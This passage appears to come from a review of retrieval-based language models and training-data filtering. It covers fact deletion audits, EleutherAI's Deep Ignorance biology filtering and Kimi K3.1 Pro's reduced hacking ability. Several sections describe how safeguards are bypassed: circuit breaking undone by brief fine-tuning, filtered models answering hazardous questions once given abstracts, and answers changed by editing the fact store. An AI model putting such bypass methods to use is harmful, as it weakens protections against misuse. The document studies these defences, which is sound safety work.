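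This small model's SimpleQA score matched GPT-4o mini's and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's on a public leaderboard. Both are old models, and the benchmark is meant to measure what a model knows unaided, so the comparison mainly shows how much a database helps.

The same idea could let developers build smaller models in general. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that did well on mathematics tests without the broad factual training of larger models. It suggests pairing such a model with a store of facts but doesn't test the combination. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that several older systems suggested retrieval during training could reduce what the weights need to hold. None of these papers shows that a frontier model trained this way would stay competitive. Feldman and colleagues also leave open how to update the store after further training changes the model.

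### Whether deleted facts are gone

If the facts are in a database, the developer should be able to make the model forget one by deleting its entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested this in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, using the 382-million-parameter model from Zhao and colleagues. They asked about each fact under three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. If the model still answers correctly in the third condition, either the fact is in its weights or the model guessed it.

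Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with retrieval off. With retrieval on, it still answered between 0.7% and 13.6% of the questions correctly, depending on the database. For example, one deleted entry gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. In a database built to be difficult, another entry listed the city as the seat of the US government, and the model found the answer there.

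The 0.11% probably understates what the weights contain. With retrieval off, the lookup returned "unknown", and a model trained to rely on lookups may rarely contradict what they return. When Zhao and colleagues disabled the database in their own test, a model of the same size still completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly. Many of those statements were easy to guess, and the scoring was more generous, so the two results don't directly conflict. An auditor who wants to know what a model remembers should also block lookups altogether, as Feldman and colleagues did.

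Deleting a fact also takes more than deleting one row. Raeesi and Roed removed every alias of each fact, and the system could still reach some of the answers. In a system like this, whoever maintains the database largely determines what the model can say.

### Filtering hazardous text from training

Limited-memory models are meant to move a large class of facts into a store, but a developer may prefer not to supply a store for dangerous facts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and measured what the resulting models could do. The work came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

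They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web text, and the last 50 billion from higher-quality and more specialised sources. Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B picked out key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. Software then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the web text.
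2. A classifier. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. Documents that scored above a threshold were removed, and the others went back in.

The classifier can distinguish advice on covering a cough from instructions for growing a pathogen, which a word search alone would confuse. It reads only the documents that the word search flags, so it used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

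The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later ones. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but also used the classifier on the later text, the final 50 billion tokens, where it removed 5.0% of documents. Without the classifier, it must have discarded a lot of harmless biology from the web text.

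The filtered models still did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a slightly lower score on one broad knowledge test with the strong filter.

The researchers used WMDP-Bio to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. Its questions, about 1,200 in all, cover harmless facts that someone would need to know before learning the dangerous ones. The filtered models scored close to chance on a fill-in version of the questions. Filtering lowered scores less on the multiple-choice version, where a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the fact.

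### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training could restore the knowledge. They trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from scientific papers on the missing subject. The models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model.

They compared this with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training to scramble the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A small amount of further training on the biology papers undid it, and so did training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores. The difference makes sense if circuit breaking only blocks access to facts still in the weights, while a filtered model never learned them.

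In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable text could be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and that material is fairly harmless. A group with its own experts might find the right papers for much less money, but nobody has measured the effort needed to assemble dangerous text.

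### Reading what the model never learned

A model that can't recall a fact may still be able to use it when given a text that states it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from papers on the filtered subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

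The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about them.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering well even when it was given the abstract. But none of the safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the abstract.

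The effect of filtering depends on who runs the model. On a hosted service, tricking a filtered model into ignoring its rules isn't enough to get a hazardous fact, because the model must first get the fact from a source. If the model searches for it, the developer can log the query, refuse it, or block the page. If the user pastes in a paper, the developer has a record of that too. EleutherAI suggests that a company could keep hazardous material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

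Someone with an open-weight model can put the papers in the context and ask the same questions on a private computer, where nobody else sees the lookup. If they don't already have the papers, downloading them may leave a record with a website. But one person could collect the papers and share them with others along with the model.

### Facts and skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar for cyberattacks by removing hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

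| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that push the limit of cyber capability. The cuts may have achieved that, since they took the model from above DeepSeek's model to below it, but they did much less to keep a capable hacking tool from the public.

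Filtering left the biology models near chance but left a lot of ability here, perhaps because hacking depends heavily on skills that ordinary programming also teaches. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 was good at adapting public techniques, building its own tools, working out why an attempt had failed, and testing each stage before moving on. A developer can find papers about a pathogen by their vocabulary, but debugging appears in almost any text about software. Removing all of it would ruin the model for programmers, and Moonshot tried to preserve general coding ability.

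O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents from the training data can keep a model from learning the facts. But a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to misuse.

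The timing of the cuts could also explain the result. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, anything K3 had already learned about hacking was still in the weights when the filtering began, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. The tests also differed, since one required facts and the other required working attacks. The Kimi result fits the idea that skills are harder to filter than facts, but a fair test would filter both fields in the same way from the start of training.

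Filtering out facts doesn't always work either. Casper and colleagues mention one test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and another in which it failed for narrow scientific topics. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it's hard to tell why some filters work and others don't. Models may also work out a missing fact from harmless text the filter let through.

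### Can an ignorant model search well?

In the test with 1,000 abstracts, the model always had exactly the right passage, which someone with a real project would first have to find. Casper and colleagues ask whether a model that is ignorant of a field can search it as well as one that knows it. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and the same could be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

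A model trained on filtered data might lack the technical term needed to find the right paper. It might also fail to distinguish a sound method from a discredited one, or to recognize that a published procedure leaves out a step. If these handicaps are large, filtering gives real protection even when the model has web access. Otherwise, filtering mainly forces the user to supply or search for the text, which helps only if someone is monitoring that activity.

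Existing evidence suggests a slight handicap. The filtered models didn't quite match the unfiltered model even when given the abstract. EleutherAI suggests that combining what a model knows with what it reads may work best. The earlier *MemoReason* experiment also found that models reasoned less well about unfamiliar material provided to them. Neither test involved a search.

The models from *Deep Ignorance* would be a good starting point for a direct test because they are public and differ mainly in their training data. Researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and fixed collection of papers, then set tasks that need several papers to solve. They would first have to train both models to use the tool, since neither has been trained to follow instructions. The result might not hold for much larger models, which could be better at learning a field as they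 read.

### What a lookup adds to accuracy

The accuracy gain from search depends on what the model already knows. The 360-million-parameter model from Feldman and colleagues gained about 21 points on SimpleQA and 33 on PopQA from its store. The larger models in the over-searching study gained only about 13 points on answerable questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing on the prompts where it chose to search.

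These tests used different questions and scoring, so their gains can't be compared exactly. Still, requiring a strong model to look up everything will probably improve its accuracy on familiar facts only slightly. The main benefit there is a record of where each answer came from. Search should help most with obscure facts and recent events, which are also what a model is least able to answer from memory if the search fails.

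The model also has to look things up at the right moments. Feldman and colleagues raised scores by up to 9.3 points by forcing a lookup before each answer instead of letting the model decide. A developer who wants a complete record also has reason to force lookups, because the model answers from memory whenever it skips one.

### Price and delay

The over-searching study assigns cost weights of 1 to a generated token, 0.25 to an input token and 500 to a search. With these weights, a short factual answer from memory has a very low total. For example, if the question "What year did the Eiffel Tower open?" and its instructions take up 50 tokens and the answer takes 20, the total is 32.5.

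| | From memory | With one search |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 20 | 35, including the query |
| Tokens of input | 50 | 5,115, including 5,000 from retrieved pages |
| Searches | 0 | 1 |
| Total cost | 32.5 | About 1,814 |

Searching makes this answer about 56 times as expensive, and most of the extra cost comes from reading the pages rather than from the search itself. In the study, the average cost only doubled, probably in part because the models wrote far more than 20 tokens even without searching.

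Costs add up in long research tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a report on the history of a chip industry for which the model made over 2,800 web searches and page fetches. If each cost as much as a search, together they would cost as much as generating 1.4 million tokens, not counting the text they returned. If each took one second and the model ran them one after another, they would take 47 minutes. Systems can run many searches at once, but not when one query depends on the result of the last.

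A private store is faster and cheaper per lookup than the web, but someone has to build it. Zhao and colleagues had to mark up their entire training text before training began, and Feldman and colleagues needed 2.2 billion entries to cover their web text as well as Wikipedia. Someone must also keep the store up to date, or the model will repeat old facts from it, as it would from its weights.

### Depending on the source

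A system that must look facts up can go wrong because of errors in its sources or its search. Most of the PopQA mistakes that Feldman and colleagues examined came from retrieving the wrong fact, and the model rarely misused the right one once it had it. When Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States from another database, the model retrieved the entry for the country's largest city instead and answered "New York City".

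An ordinary model has some defence against false entries because it can check what it retrieves against what it learned in training, as Qwen2.5-14B did when it flagged altered dates. A model that never learned the date has no such check and will repeat a false entry as readily as a true one, so anyone who can edit the store can change the model's answers without touching its weights. Zhao and colleagues note that such mistakes are at least easy to trace, because an auditor can find the false value in the database.

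Searching the open web also sends queries to other companies, and the more a system has to look up, the more of a private conversation those queries can reveal. A company can avoid this by having its system search a store of documents on its own computers, but the system can then find only what the company has already collected.
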